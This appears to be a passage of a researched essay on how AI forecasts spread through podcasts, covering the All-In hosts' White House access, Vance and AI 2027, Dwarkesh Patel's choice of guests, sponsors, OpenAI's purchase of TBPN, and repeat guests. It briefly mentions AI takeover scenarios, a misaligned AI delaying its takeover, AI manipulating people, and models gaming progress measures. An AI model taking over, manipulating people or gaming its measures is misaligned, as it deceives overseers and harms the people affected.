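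Trump was not necessarily repeating something he had heard on the show, despite the order of events. Basu doesn't report that he listened to the episode, and Sacks had been advising him along these lines for more than a year. Trump was also on a call with Huang, who has his own relationship with the president and a commercial interest in selling more chips.

The White House did not deny that the hosts have access, and its spokesman Kush Desai defended it. He told Basu that Trump listens to "a variety of opinions from a variety of subject matter experts" and credited the president's "open line of communication with tech leaders" with widening America's technological lead. These comments don't show how much weight Trump gives to each adviser.

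### Listening, advising and announcing

A podcast can be connected to government in at least three ways:

- **Officials listen.** They hear a forecast on the show and may change their minds.
- **Hosts become advisers.** They take their opinions into government with them, as some newsletter authors have also done.
- **Politicians announce positions.** They go on the show to tell its audience what they already think.

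A podcast distributes a forecast to policymakers only if officials listen to it. Basu's evidence is mainly about hosts becoming advisers, and Trump's call to the summit was an announcement, so neither shows much about whether officials listen. The closest evidence is the claim, in an Axios profile of Palihapitiya, that his opinions carry weight in the White House and with "hundreds of thousands" of listeners. But officials who value his opinions may hear them from him directly rather than through a podcast.

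All-In probably helps its hosts, but its effect is hard to separate from that of their other advantages. The show makes them famous and brings investors, executives and politicians together. Sacks has also given his blessing to a campaign operation of more than $100 million that supports Trump's AI agenda in the midterm elections. Without All-In, a rich investor with his connections might have become the president's adviser on AI anyway.

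Politicians who announce positions on podcasts sometimes sound quite different from their own administration. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance told the Christian podcaster Bryce Crawford that a "burial ceremony" for a retired AI model made him very uncomfortable. He also called using AI for marital advice "kind of satanic". The interview told Crawford's audience what Vance thinks of AI, but there is no sign that Vance learned anything about AI from Crawford.

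### What Vance said about AI 2027

Vance is also the most senior official known to have come across a detailed takeover scenario. His interview with the columnist Ross Douthat came out on 21 May 2025, six days after Douthat published a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo about AI 2027. Douthat explains in *JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies* that Vance had offered the interview himself. They met in Rome and talked mostly about Catholicism, immigration and trade.

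Near the end, Douthat mentioned that his previous guest had been making "prophecies of imminent AI-driven doom", and asked how much Vance worried about AI's less apocalyptic effects. After listing several worries, Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," but added that he had not heard the episode. Douthat replied that anyone who had read the paper had got the gist. Both of Vance's remarks appear in a machine transcript of *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025) and in the edited transcript quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #117*.

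Vance named neither AI 2027 nor Kokotajlo, but it is hard to see what else he could have meant. Rodriguez and Cox simply count Vance among the scenario's readers in their introduction to an 80,000 Hours episode on Kokotajlo's later work. Vance didn't say how he had found the scenario or whether he had read all of it. A podcast, a newsletter, a member of his staff or a friend in Silicon Valley might have led him to it. But he said he had read the scenario and skipped the podcast about it, which counts against the idea that podcasts are the main route to policymakers.

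Mowshowitz treats the episode as an argument for writing essays, and adds that *Situational Awareness* reached Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter. He quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who points out that senior politicians and their staff will get their information from somewhere. If they don't read a forecaster's essay, they may hear about the subject from a guest on CNBC. This is a reason for forecasters to publish, but it doesn't show that their readers come to agree with them.

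Vance did not seem to have adopted the timeline of AI 2027, which describes superintelligence arriving within a few years. He agreed when Douthat suggested that he was predicting relatively slow change. He compared AI to the cash machine, which had not put bank tellers out of work, and thought that truck drivers might get more sleep and higher wages. He was more worried about teenagers becoming attached to chatbots, and about a world with "no cybersecurity", where people could no longer assume their bank accounts were safe.

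Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could end up "enslaved" to AI controlled by China. His answer could discourage someone who hoped the scenario would win support for a pause. But he didn't reject the idea, even though only three months earlier he had told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

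Neither interpretation shows what AI 2027 changed. US policymakers had worried about a technology race with China for years before the scenario appeared. Vance's speech in Paris was a prepared statement of policy, while in Rome he was answering an interviewer's direct question.

Vance's answers may also have been aimed at people in the technology industry who feared that worried voters would lead politicians to regulate AI. *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, published in the newsletter Slow Boring, interpreted them as a pitch to this group. It credited Vance with engaging with the subject, but pointed out that the number of bank tellers peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half. If this interpretation is right, Vance used the interview to announce a position, although it also produced the best evidence of what he had read.

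### Which forecasts have access

The hosts of the podcast with the best access in Washington argue against AI takeover scenarios. People who worry that podcasts favour confident and vivid forecasters often have those scenarios in mind, but these hosts can be just as confident as the people they call doomers. In its profile, Axios described Palihapitiya as more introspective than in the past, "but no less certain" about current issues and the future of technology. The hosts' confidence doesn't show how often their predictions come true.

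Someone who dismisses a possible catastrophe as a hoax is in effect forecasting a probability close to zero, and needs good evidence for that just as much as someone who forecasts 90%.

All-In's access has not settled the question of AI risk within government either. Most of the national security practitioners surveyed in 2026 thought the risk of losing control of AI was at least as high as they could accept, even though Sacks had spent the previous year helping to set a policy that treated that risk as secondary. The practitioners may not listen to All-In, or they may listen and disagree.

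According to Basu, people inside AI labs now fear that warnings about catastrophe will be seen as opposition to Trump. Officials might then accept or reject a forecast based on the political side it seems to come from, however carefully the forecaster stated the probabilities.

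## How hosts choose their guests

In his 2024 progress update, the March 2025 question-and-answer episode and a January 2026 job advert, Patel explained how he chooses guests. He could be wrong about why he likes someone, but his explanations are specific enough to compare with the guests he invited.

### Patel's criteria

Patel chooses guests by asking himself whether he wants to spend one or two weeks reading everything they have written. He gives this preparation more weight than the conversation because the conversation takes only a few hours. Patel said in 2025 that influential people often ask to come on the show, but that influence doesn't make someone interesting to study.

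Patel also thinks a guest's fame does little to increase his audience. His most popular guest by far is Sarah Paine, a historian who was not well known to the public when he first interviewed her. David Reich, a geneticist who studies ancient DNA, is second, followed by the heads of Microsoft and Meta. Patel guessed that Douglas and Bricken, or Aschenbrenner, came next, ahead of the heads of AI labs.

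In January 2026, the Dwarkesh Podcast advert *Hiring scouts to help me find guests* offered $100 an hour to people who could find Patel more guests like Paine and Reich. He wanted about one scout each for biology, history, economics, mathematics and physics, and AI and hardware. They were to look for guests with deep expertise who could connect their subject to other big questions. He thought academics often hide this ability in their published work, so he needed scouts who had heard them talk.

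Patel's model guest was Reich, whom he praised for giving qualifiers and then speculating anyway, which Patel called "very important". For example, Reich reports a genetic gradient between northern and southern India, says he could be wrong, and then suggests that the caste system has kept groups from intermarrying for thousands of years.

A cautious forecaster can meet this standard. Christiano hedged his numbers and still described a takeover step by step. Hosts would probably not invite someone who refused to go beyond published results, even if their forecasts were better.

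In the advert, Patel also asks fairly openly for vividness. He found the arguments for explosive economic growth unsatisfying because he couldn't picture what would be happening. He wanted a guest who knew engineering or physics as well as economics, had "a penchant for sci-fi" and could be specific about things like computers in space. An economist who expected growth to speed up slightly would have little to offer him here.

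His question about biology was more sceptical. He wrote that the cost of sequencing a genome has fallen a million-fold in three decades, but that cures don't seem to be arriving any faster. He wanted a researcher able to judge whether AI could plausibly make drug discovery 10 or 100 times faster.

Patel's schedule gives him another reason to prefer good talkers. In 2024 he was averaging one interview every two weeks, and if he doesn't air an episode, he loses a couple of weeks of preparation, travel and production. He wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a faster pace would let him take more risks. An obscure scholar might become the next Paine or might "wilt under the camera", and an amateur travel writer might have travelled widely but be poor at quick conversation.

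For a host who makes 26 episodes a year, one failed episode is about 4% of his output. At two episodes a week, it would be about 1%. Once he has spent two weeks preparing, that time shouldn't affect whether he airs the episode. Before he sends the invitation, though, the time he would have to spend is a good reason to choose someone who has already spoken well elsewhere. The long preparation that improves his interviews therefore also makes it harder for him to risk inviting an awkward speaker. Such a speaker may still be an excellent forecaster, since estimating probabilities well doesn't require quick replies.

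### Friends and acquaintances

Patel found Paine when he asked on Twitter whom to interview about the Second World War and the writer Tanner Greer recommended her. Several of his AI guests were friends, including Douglas, Bricken and Aschenbrenner. In September 2026 Patel brought together John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, and introduced them as some of the most insightful AI researchers he knew at "openish companies".

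He describes this as a loop. Good episodes let him meet researchers, who become friends and teach him things that make the next episodes better. The group chat in which lab researchers give him ideas is part of this loop. He doubts he would be covering AI as much if he had not moved to San Francisco.

Friendship can improve an interview. Patel warned Douglas and Bricken that their 2024 episode might be too technical to be popular. When it went viral, he credited their friendship in part, because listeners could hear the conversation the three would have had at dinner. But people who talk to each other constantly may share assumptions that none of them thinks to question.

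Patel's friends at AI labs also keep some of what they know secret. In the advert, he wondered whether training a model by rewarding it on one kind of task also makes it better at others, which matters a lot for timelines. He wrote that his friends who do this training "obviously wouldn't tell me". He can invite guests who know the answer, but they may not be free to share it.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen also became a guest through personal contact. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Branwen recalls meeting Patel at a private conference, liking him, and later agreeing to an interview on the condition that Patel publish no audio or video of it. Patel tried voice actors and synthetic voices, then re-enacted the conversation with his friend Chris Painter and replaced Painter with an animated figure.

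Patel was interested in Branwen as one of the first people to foresee how far scaling would take language models, more than for his camera presence. But he still wanted a video, because hardly anyone who watches the show will read a transcript. He chose Painter to perform in Branwen's place, for better chemistry.

### New guests and famous guests

Gwern has also suggested choosing guests using two terms from finance, "alpha" and "beta". Alpha is profit from finding something that other investors have missed, while beta is the return from following the market. A guest with alpha has things to say that nobody has heard, so even an obvious question gets a new answer. Paine was such a guest when Patel found her. Famous guests have usually given their answers many times and are practised at returning to a prepared message. A host can get something new from them only by asking harder questions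 than other hosts did.

One reader reasonably objected that a guest who is overexposed elsewhere can still be new to a particular show's audience. A lab chief's tenth interview may be the first a congressional aide hears, although an investor who has heard the other nine will learn little from it.

Hosts who look for unheard ideas give obscure forecasters a chance, including cautious ones, but also favour people who have changed their minds or have something surprising to report. A forecaster who concludes from a year of evidence that last year's estimate still holds has little news to offer, even if they are right.

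### A worked example

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 forecasters expect transformative AI within five years, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Suppose also that 60% of those 200 are vivid speakers, compared with 20% of the other 800, and that hosts are five times as likely to invite a vivid speaker as a forecaster who isn't one.

| | Within five years | Later |
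|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 200 | 800 |
| Vivid speakers | 120 | 160 |
| Other speakers | 80 | 640 |
| Relative number of invitations | 120 × 5 + 80 = 680 | 160 × 5 + 640 = 1,440 |

People with short timelines make up 20% of the forecasters but receive about 32% of the invitations (680 of every 2,120). This can happen even if the hosts don't care about timelines.

If the same number of forecasters are vivid but they make up 28% of each group, the share of guests with short timelines stays at 20%. If the table's percentages are swapped, so that 60% of people with longer timelines and 20% of people with short timelines are vivid, the share falls to about 12%. A preference for vivid guests therefore changes the timelines that listeners hear only if vividness and timelines are correlated.

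In any case, the guests are more vivid than forecasters as a whole. In the first two versions, vivid speakers make up 28% of forecasters but 66% of guests. Listeners could hear a representative range of dates and still rarely hear anyone discuss them drily.

Nobody appears to have measured whether people with short timelines give more vivid forecasts, but it would make sense if they did. Someone who expects a transformation within five years can describe it year by year, as Kokotajlo and his co-authors did in AI 2027, while someone who expects it in 40 years would have to guess at most of the details. But a forecaster can also be vivid about why they expect today's AI to disappoint.

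A host's social circle could easily matter more than a preference for vivid speakers. If half the people a host knows expect transformative AI within five years, then half the guests will too, even if the host picks them at random. Adding the preference for vivid speakers from the table would raise this to about 65%. In these examples, the social circle adds 30 percentage points and the preference for vivid speakers adds 12 to 15.

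Either effect would be hard to detect by counting one show's guests. If a show has ten AI guests in a year, an unbiased host would have two with short timelines on average, and the host in the table would have about three. But an unbiased host would have three or more in about one year out of three by chance.

### Guests who doubted short timelines

Patel has given plenty of time to people who expect slower progress. Tyler Cowen argued on the show that bottlenecks would prevent explosive growth. In September 2025 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI through rewards), said that large language models were a dead end because they couldn't learn from experience on the job. Three weeks later Andrej Karpathy, who had worked at OpenAI and Tesla, said that AGI was about a decade away.

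In the advert for scouts, Patel gave Karpathy as an example of the kind of guest he wanted. He wrote that it was extremely rare to find an expert in a fast-moving field with "no vested interest in a particular company or approach". Such independence is a good reason to trust a guest, and it has no obvious connection with short timelines.

These interviews are good evidence that Patel does not select simply for short timelines, but much weaker evidence that he does not prefer confident, vivid speakers. Sutton used the vivid phrase "dead end" about the most successful technology in the field. In the worked example, he and Karpathy would be two of the 160 vivid speakers with longer timelines.

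Paine's popularity shows that a show like Patel's can attract an audience without famous guests or discussion of AI. Because she is a historian, it doesn't show which AI forecasters Patel prefers.

### When the host is also a forecaster

Patel (2026) gave his own forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

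His argument starts with mathematics. In 2023, language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In autumn 2026, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems with a $1 million prize each. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI can prove things but shows little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields.

Patel replied that AI research depends less on such talents than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, while AI labs mostly want whatever makes training work better. A computer can measure that, so trying huge numbers of combinations of existing ideas could be very productive. He also cited METR, an AI evaluation organization that spent three months inside Anthropic and found that its progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier.

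The last step in the argument is from automating research to automating everything else. Patel still considers GPT-6 narrow because it can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. But he argued that if automated researchers made as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, they would soon produce systems as generally capable as people.

One critic, Cindy Wu, answered that the hard part is finding measures of progress that a model can't game. Patel suggested several, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Wu had also argued that he overlooked the work of preparing data. He replied that recent improvements in data came mainly from filtering it better and using models to generate text, both of which are ordinary work for AI researchers.

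A host who holds a view this strongly might invite people who share it, and the timing of Patel's interviews gives some reason to suspect that he does. Sutton and Karpathy came on while Patel was arguing that models lacked basic learning abilities. The Christiano interview came out three days after the essay on superintelligence by 2030, and Mowshowitz noted that, more than usual, the interview gave the guest a chance to "deliver an urgent message". Patel thanked Thomas Larsen for working on the essay with him. Larsen was one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on AI 2027, and Kokotajlo was a guest two weeks later.

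Patel's guests may also have influenced him, since he says he spent the autumn debating the question on and off the podcast. Or they may all have been reacting to the same news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, places Patel and Christiano among many people who reconsidered their timelines after the METR report.

Patel also looks for disagreement, and paired Kokotajlo with Erdil, who expects slower progress. In 2024 he considered writing down his own view before each interview and asking the guest to explain why Patel was "a total moron". This approach would get more out of guests who disagreed with him.

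### Sponsors, investments and owners

Patel's show relies on advertising, and some of the advertisers sell AI. The sponsors of his September 2026 episode on recursive self-improvement included Grok Bot, an AI agent from Elon Musk's xAI, and Antithesis, a software-testing company that pointed out in its message that AI agents are writing more and more software. Both companies benefit if listeners expect agents to keep improving.

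A sponsor could affect the choice of guests without asking for anything, because a host might avoid inviting someone who would call the sponsor's product useless. There is no sign that Patel has done this, and the show already carried advertising when he invited Sutton and Karpathy. He says he turns down most potential sponsors and accepts only companies he thinks are great. This protects listeners from bad products, but it also means he takes money from companies whose prospects he already believes in.

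He has also invested in the industry. After he interviewed Mark Zuckerberg, his business account was 23 cents overdrawn, and when the advertising money arrived he put it into Nvidia. He told the story as a joke when Bricken asked how he was preparing for fast timelines. If he still owned the shares when he interviewed Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, in April 2026, he had a small financial interest in the company, but he still pressed Huang hard. The hosts of All-In, who are professional investors, have much larger financial interests.

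In April 2026 the AI lab OpenAI bought the Technology Business Programming Network (Simo, *OpenAI acquires TBPN*, 2026), a talk show that John Coogan and Jordi Hays stream live for three hours every weekday. The hosts combine friendly interviews with industry gossip, and bang a giant gong when a startup raises money (Michigan Public, *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'*, 2026).

OpenAI bought TBPN for a price in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to a Financial Times report cited in PPC Land's *OpenAI buys TBPN, the tech show that never asked hard questions*. TBPN had about 345,000 followers on X and 74,000 subscribers on YouTube, so a price of $200 million would be nearly $500 per follower or subscriber. OpenAI was presumably paying for the hosts' marketing skill and for a regular audience that includes founders, wealthy investors and executives.

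Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, promised that TBPN would keep choosing its own guests and making its own editorial decisions. In the same message, Simo said the team would report to Chris Lehane in OpenAI's strategy organization and help with the company's communications. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he didn't expect the hosts to "go any easier on us". The show was friendly to the industry before the sale, and Altman had invested in Coogan's first company more than a decade earlier.

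Simo's promise covers the hosts' choice of whom to invite, but the people they invite may still decline. The head of a rival lab, or a researcher who wants to accuse OpenAI of recklessness, may prefer a show that OpenAI doesn't own. Margaret O'Mara, a historian at the University of Washington, told Michigan Public that OpenAI also risks viewers taking TBPN less seriously if they come to see it as a company organ.

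### Other ways of choosing guests

Gwern criticized Lex Fridman for inviting the most famous guests he could get, however often they had spoken elsewhere, and learning little new from them. Famous people in technology are often executives with products to sell, so a show that chose guests this way would feature them more than independent forecasters. Dwarkesh Patel has also interviewed executives such as Zuckerberg and Huang, so his choice of guests differs from Fridman's only in degree.

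80,000 Hours is a careers charity, so the hosts of its podcast have a reason to choose guests who can help someone decide what to work on. This would explain the episode with Olsson and Ziegler. It could also favor researchers who think AI is very dangerous, because they can suggest many jobs that need doing, while a researcher who thinks the danger is small may have no career advice to give about it.

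The journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose launched their new show, Machine Gods, with the US public broadcaster NPR in October 2026. In *Introducing Machine Gods* (Newton and Roose, 2026), they offered listeners "considered uncertainty" and said they would admit when they didn't know what to think. They placed themselves between sceptics, who think language models can't reach superintelligence, and "accelerationists", who want governments to push the technology forward as fast as possible. They argued that both groups hold opinions that suit their own interests.

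Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, the hosts of *Machine Gods*, have ties to the AI industry, such as Newton's fiancé, who works at Anthropic. The show's backers include the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and the Hewlett Foundation, according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026). The hosts say funders will have no influence over editorial decisions.

Hosts who are uncertain about the future of AI can still choose guests who are sure about it. For their second episode, Newton and Roose invited two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. Almost any host would have wanted these guests, whatever their AI timelines, because they had a dramatic story and first-hand knowledge. NPR (2026) announced the show in September and promised access to "the leaders actively shaping the future of technology". Such leaders are the guests most likely to arrive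 with a prepared message.

Newton and Roose also said that people who warn of catastrophe are worth listening to because they "have been right about a lot of things for a long time". Choosing guests by their record is the policy most likely to favour accurate forecasters, provided the host counts wrong predictions as well as right ones.

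## Repeat guests, launch tours and the appearance of agreement

Hosts often invite guests who have already appeared on their show or on others. In autumn 2026 alone, John Schulman, Paul Christiano, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil returned to Patel's podcast.

A guest circuit usually starts with a new report or book, which gives hosts a reason to book the author now. A good first appearance makes the next invitation safer, because the next host can watch the recording. Publishers also pay publicists to offer authors to shows, and mutual friends suggest guests.

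These habits can make one forecaster far more prominent than another who is just as good. Suppose two forecasters have each been on one podcast, and each of the next ten hosts picks one of them at random, with odds in proportion to their past appearances. Whoever gets the first invitation has a two-thirds chance of getting the second. In this model, known as a Pólya urn, every split of the ten invitations from 10–0 to 0–10 is equally likely. The chance that one or the other forecaster gets at least eight is therefore 6 in 11, or about 55%. If the hosts tossed coins instead, it would be about 11%. Real hosts consider much more than past appearances, but early luck can still account for much of the difference between two forecasters' lists of podcasts.

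### Situational Awareness, June 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024, the same day that Patel's four-and-a-half-hour interview with him, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, came out. The two men helped promote each other's work. Patel mentioned the essay within the first two minutes and linked to it from the episode page. Aschenbrenner posted the interview on his own site, For Our Posterity, as *Dwarkesh podcast on SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*, above a sign-up form for his newsletter.

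Several other items followed:

- **10 June:** Zvi Mowshowitz wrote up the interview in *On Dwarksh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Zvi, 2024). He roughly accepted Aschenbrenner's assumptions about capabilities and timelines so that he could discuss the consequences. The Nonlinear Library, which uses text-to-speech software to turn blog posts into podcast episodes, made an audio version.
- **2 August:** The law and security publication Lawfare ran a critical reply. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that the case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.
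- **30 September:** Aschenbrenner spoke with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson at Stanford.

Someone who listened to the interview and then the audio version of Mowshowitz's post would have heard the same person's case for AGI by 2027 on two podcasts. The Stanford talk also repeated a growth rate and a comparison that Aschenbrenner had used on Patel's show. According to the abstract in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), the computing power used to train leading models is growing about threefold a year, and GPT-2 is comparable to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student.

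The interview also shows how one guest's ideas can end up in another guest's episode. Aschenbrenner argued that a model might learn as a student learns from a difficult maths textbook, by trying problems, failing and working out why. Patel said this might sound familiar because it had been part of a question he asked Schulman, his previous guest. He said that before interviews he has dinner with Aschenbrenner, Sholto Douglas and a few others, and they discuss what he should ask. Regular listeners heard the idea in two consecutive episodes, first from the host and then from a guest, although it had probably come from one group of friends.

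### AI 2027, April 2025

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo runs, published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025, also on the same day as a long Patel interview. The guests were Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander, who had helped write the scenario. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Patel said he had long wanted Alexander on the show, and Alexander confirmed that he had never done a podcast before. Without the launch, Patel may not have been able to get Alexander as a guest.

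Patel started out sceptical, but said he had changed his mind about an intelligence explosion three or four times while talking to his two guests and preparing rebuttals. These conversations probably improved his objections, but they also gave the guests several chances to persuade him before listeners heard anything.

Within weeks, the AI Futures Project listed its media appearances in a blog post, *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. By then 166,000 people had watched the Patel interview. Kokotajlo had also appeared on the New York Times technology podcast Hard Fork, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show and the podcast Win Win. He and his co-author Eli Lifland had been on Lawfare's podcast on 15 April, and an appearance on Next Big Idea was coming. The team joked in the post that it had received invitations from "something like a million podcasts".

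Kokotajlo had been a podcast guest before the report. According to the description of Hard Fork's *Big Tech's Tariff Chaos + A.I. 2027 + Llama Drama*, he "returns to the show", so the hosts already knew how he came across.

Other shows discussed the scenario without its authors. The statistician Nate Silver and the writer Maria Konnikova, who both play poker, went through it on their podcast Risky Business and debated whether AI could manipulate people effectively. Silver said that good poker players can avoid being manipulated. Konnikova replied that this is easy in poker, where players know their opponents are out to beat them, but harder in real life, where people have to stay open to genuine cooperation. Liron Shapira of Doom Debates thought the scenario did not go far enough. These hosts gave their own reactions and disagreed with the authors in different directions, so they added more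 opinions than another interview with Kokotajlo would have.

Alexander's newsletter was less independent. In Astral Codex Ten, he recommended the project's blog and disclosed that he had written or co-written several of its posts, including the round-up of media appearances. Someone who followed Patel's podcast, Astral Codex Ten and the project's blog would have heard about AI 2027 from three sources, but Alexander was involved in all of them.

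### Kokotajlo's appearances, 2025 to 2026

Kokotajlo kept giving interviews after the launch. He discussed automated coding, transparency and communication between AIs in the Future of Life Institute's *Why the AI Race Ends in Disaster*. He also talked to Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast, and returned in July 2026 for an episode titled *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (80,000 Hours, 2026). A few days after that recording, he was back on Lawfare.

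The plan in that title was *AI 2040: Plan A*, his group's second big scenario, which is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the US and China agree to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion, verify each other's compliance, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

These were his main long interviews:

| Date | Show | What was new | What was repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2025 | Patel, with Alexander | AI 2027, month by month | The approach of Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, which stopped before 2027 |
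| April 2025 | Hard Fork | How to avoid the worst outcomes | The new predictions |
| 15 April 2025 | Lawfare, with Lifland | The best and worst cases, for an audience interested in law and security | The scenario |
| 15 May 2025 | Douthat | A guess of 2028 instead of 2027; democracy and consciousness | The scenario, including both endings |
| 9 September 2025 (recorded) | Rodriguez | A median of 2029; a 10–20% chance of a long plateau | A video summary of AI 2027; robot factories |
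| 27–28 July 2026 (recorded) | Rodriguez and Cox | AI 2040, with a 5–20% chance that something like it happens | Superintelligence within a few years |
| 3 August 2026 (recorded) | Lawfare | A possible regret about AI 2040 | A recap of AI 2027; definitions of AGI and superintelligence |
| 27 November 2026 | Patel, with Erdil | Full automation of AI research slightly likelier than not in 2027 | Automated research as the route to superintelligence |

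Much of the repetition was for new listeners. The first 80,000 Hours interview opened with a video summary of AI 2027, and Lawfare's host asked what the scenario was "for those who were living under a rock". Kokotajlo also reused some examples. He told Douthat that superintelligent AI could convert car factories to make robots, much as the US converted them to make bombers in the Second World War, and he gave Rodriguez the same example four months later.

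His dates changed the most between interviews. According to Rodriguez, his median was 2027 when he published the scenario. It had moved to 2029 by September 2025, partly because of a METR study in which AI assistants slowed experienced programmers down while the programmers thought they were working faster. In July 2026, his median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, and by November he thought it slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. These figures are not all forecasts of the same event, but his expectations moved later and then earlier. Someone who heard only his two interviews with Patel could think he had expected 2027 all along.

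His possible regret was that nothing important happens in AI 2040 until the US reaches a deal with China. He told Lawfare that serious regulation at home should probably come first and would make a deal more likely. This was a change from the published plan, although he had made a similar point to Rodriguez the week before. Lawfare released the conversation twice, on the Lawfare Daily feed on 7 August and the Scaling Laws feed on 11 August, so anyone counting episodes would record two appearances.

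### How many opinions listeners hear

Someone who hears ten guests predict superintelligence soon may feel that ten experts agree. How much this should persuade them depends on whether the guests' errors are correlated, meaning that when one guest's date is too early, the others' tend to be too.

Averaging several forecasts helps because some errors cancel out. Suppose there are *n* forecasts, each with an error variance (the average squared error) of *v*, and the average correlation between their errors is *r*. The error variance of their average is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. If *m* forecasts were completely independent, the variance of their average would be *v* / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

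*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten guests whose opinions have a correlation of 0.6 count as 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6, independent opinions. The 0.6 is an assumption, because nobody appears to have measured the correlation between AI forecasters on podcasts. If it were 0.2, the ten guests would count as about 3.6 independent opinions. One guest heard ten times counts as exactly one, because the correlation is 1.

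If guests' errors have a correlation of 0.6, hearing more guests from the same group hardly helps. An eleventh guest raises the effective number of independent forecasters by less than 0.01, and even a million guests couldn't raise it above 1.7. A forecaster of equal skill whose errors were independent of the group's would raise it by 1, but only if the listener gave that person about 39% of the weight and the other ten combined 61%. Few people would do this after hearing ten guests agree and one disagree.

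These guests' views are probably substantially correlated. Kokotajlo, Alexander, Lifland and Thomas Larsen worked on the same scenario, and Larsen later helped Patel with his essay on superintelligence. Patel began his November 2026 interview with Kokotajlo and Erdil by saying that he and Christiano had both already explained why extreme superintelligence could come soon. Mowshowitz noted that Christiano had also given three lectures with the same message.

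Forecasters can give different dates and still have correlated errors. Larsen's median for superintelligence without a slowdown was 2030, which Kokotajlo considered rather late. But both are influenced by how quickly AI has been getting better at long tasks. If this progress is a poor guide to when AI can automate research, both forecasts will probably be too early.

The AI Futures Project ran into the same problem when it invited sceptics to bet against AI 2027. Most of the bets people offered depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. The project asked for less correlated bets, since it would otherwise win or lose nearly all of them together.

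On launch day, Alexander pointed out on Patel's show that the estimate for advanced AI on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from about 2050 to 2030 over five years, close to his team's view. This is better evidence of wide agreement than ten podcast interviews, because many more people contribute to the estimate. But people who forecast AI on Metaculus probably also read the essays and listen to the podcasts, so their errors may be correlated with the guests'.

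A listener has to follow several shows to mistake one guest's repeated appearances for agreement among different guests. Glenn Beck and Patel probably share few listeners, and someone who follows only one would hear Kokotajlo once. A group can make this mistake more easily. If three people at a meeting each mention a podcast guest who predicted superintelligence by 2028, the others may not realize that all three heard the same person.

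### Repetition and expertise

A guest may also appear often because they know a lot, and hosts had good reasons to want Kokotajlo. He had worked at OpenAI and had risked losing millions of dollars in shares by refusing to promise not to criticize the company. In 2021 he had written a forecast that Alexander told Patel was almost exactly right, though Kokotajlo himself said he had got "a bunch of stuff wrong".

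Invitations from ten hosts are some evidence that a forecaster is worth hearing if each host examined the forecaster's work and decided independently. A tenth host who invites the forecaster because the first nine did adds almost no evidence, but listeners usually can't tell how the hosts decided.

Later interviews can be harder than the first, because critics have had time to find problems. Peter Johnson, one of the critics the AI Futures Project answered in its round-up, objected that a model behind the 2027 date predicts AGI within a few years however weak the AI is at the start. The model extrapolates the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and assumes that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time, the doublings take 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … months, which never adds up to more than 60. The model then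 predicts AI that can do tasks of any length within five years, whether it starts with tasks that take an hour or a second.

The team admitted that this part of the model was "quick-and-dirty" but said it had relied more on a second forecast, which this problem affected much less. Patel could hardly have raised the objection on launch day, before outsiders had examined the model. Sixteen months later, in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Daniel Filan and Lifland went through the scenario piece by piece, discussing when the length of tasks becomes infinite, why there would be so few leading companies, and why a misaligned AI would wait so long before taking over. Someone who already knew the scenario would learn more from this than from another summary.

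But a return visit isn't always tougher. When Kokotajlo came back to Lawfare, the host, Kevin Frazier, praised the team's "epistemic humility" and promised to assign AI 2040 to his students. The friendly interview still produced a correction, because Kokotajlo brought up his regret himself, as an aside, when Frazier asked about Congress.

### The sceptics' circuit

People who doubt that superintelligence is near have their own shows and regular guests. Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes a newsletter, argues on his podcast Better Offline that the AI industry has oversold its products and can't earn back what it spends. His guests have included Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, and Adam Becker, a science writer. Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, which attacks Silicon Valley's predictions about the future, came out in the same month as AI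 2027, so he too had something to promote when hosts were looking for people to talk about AI.

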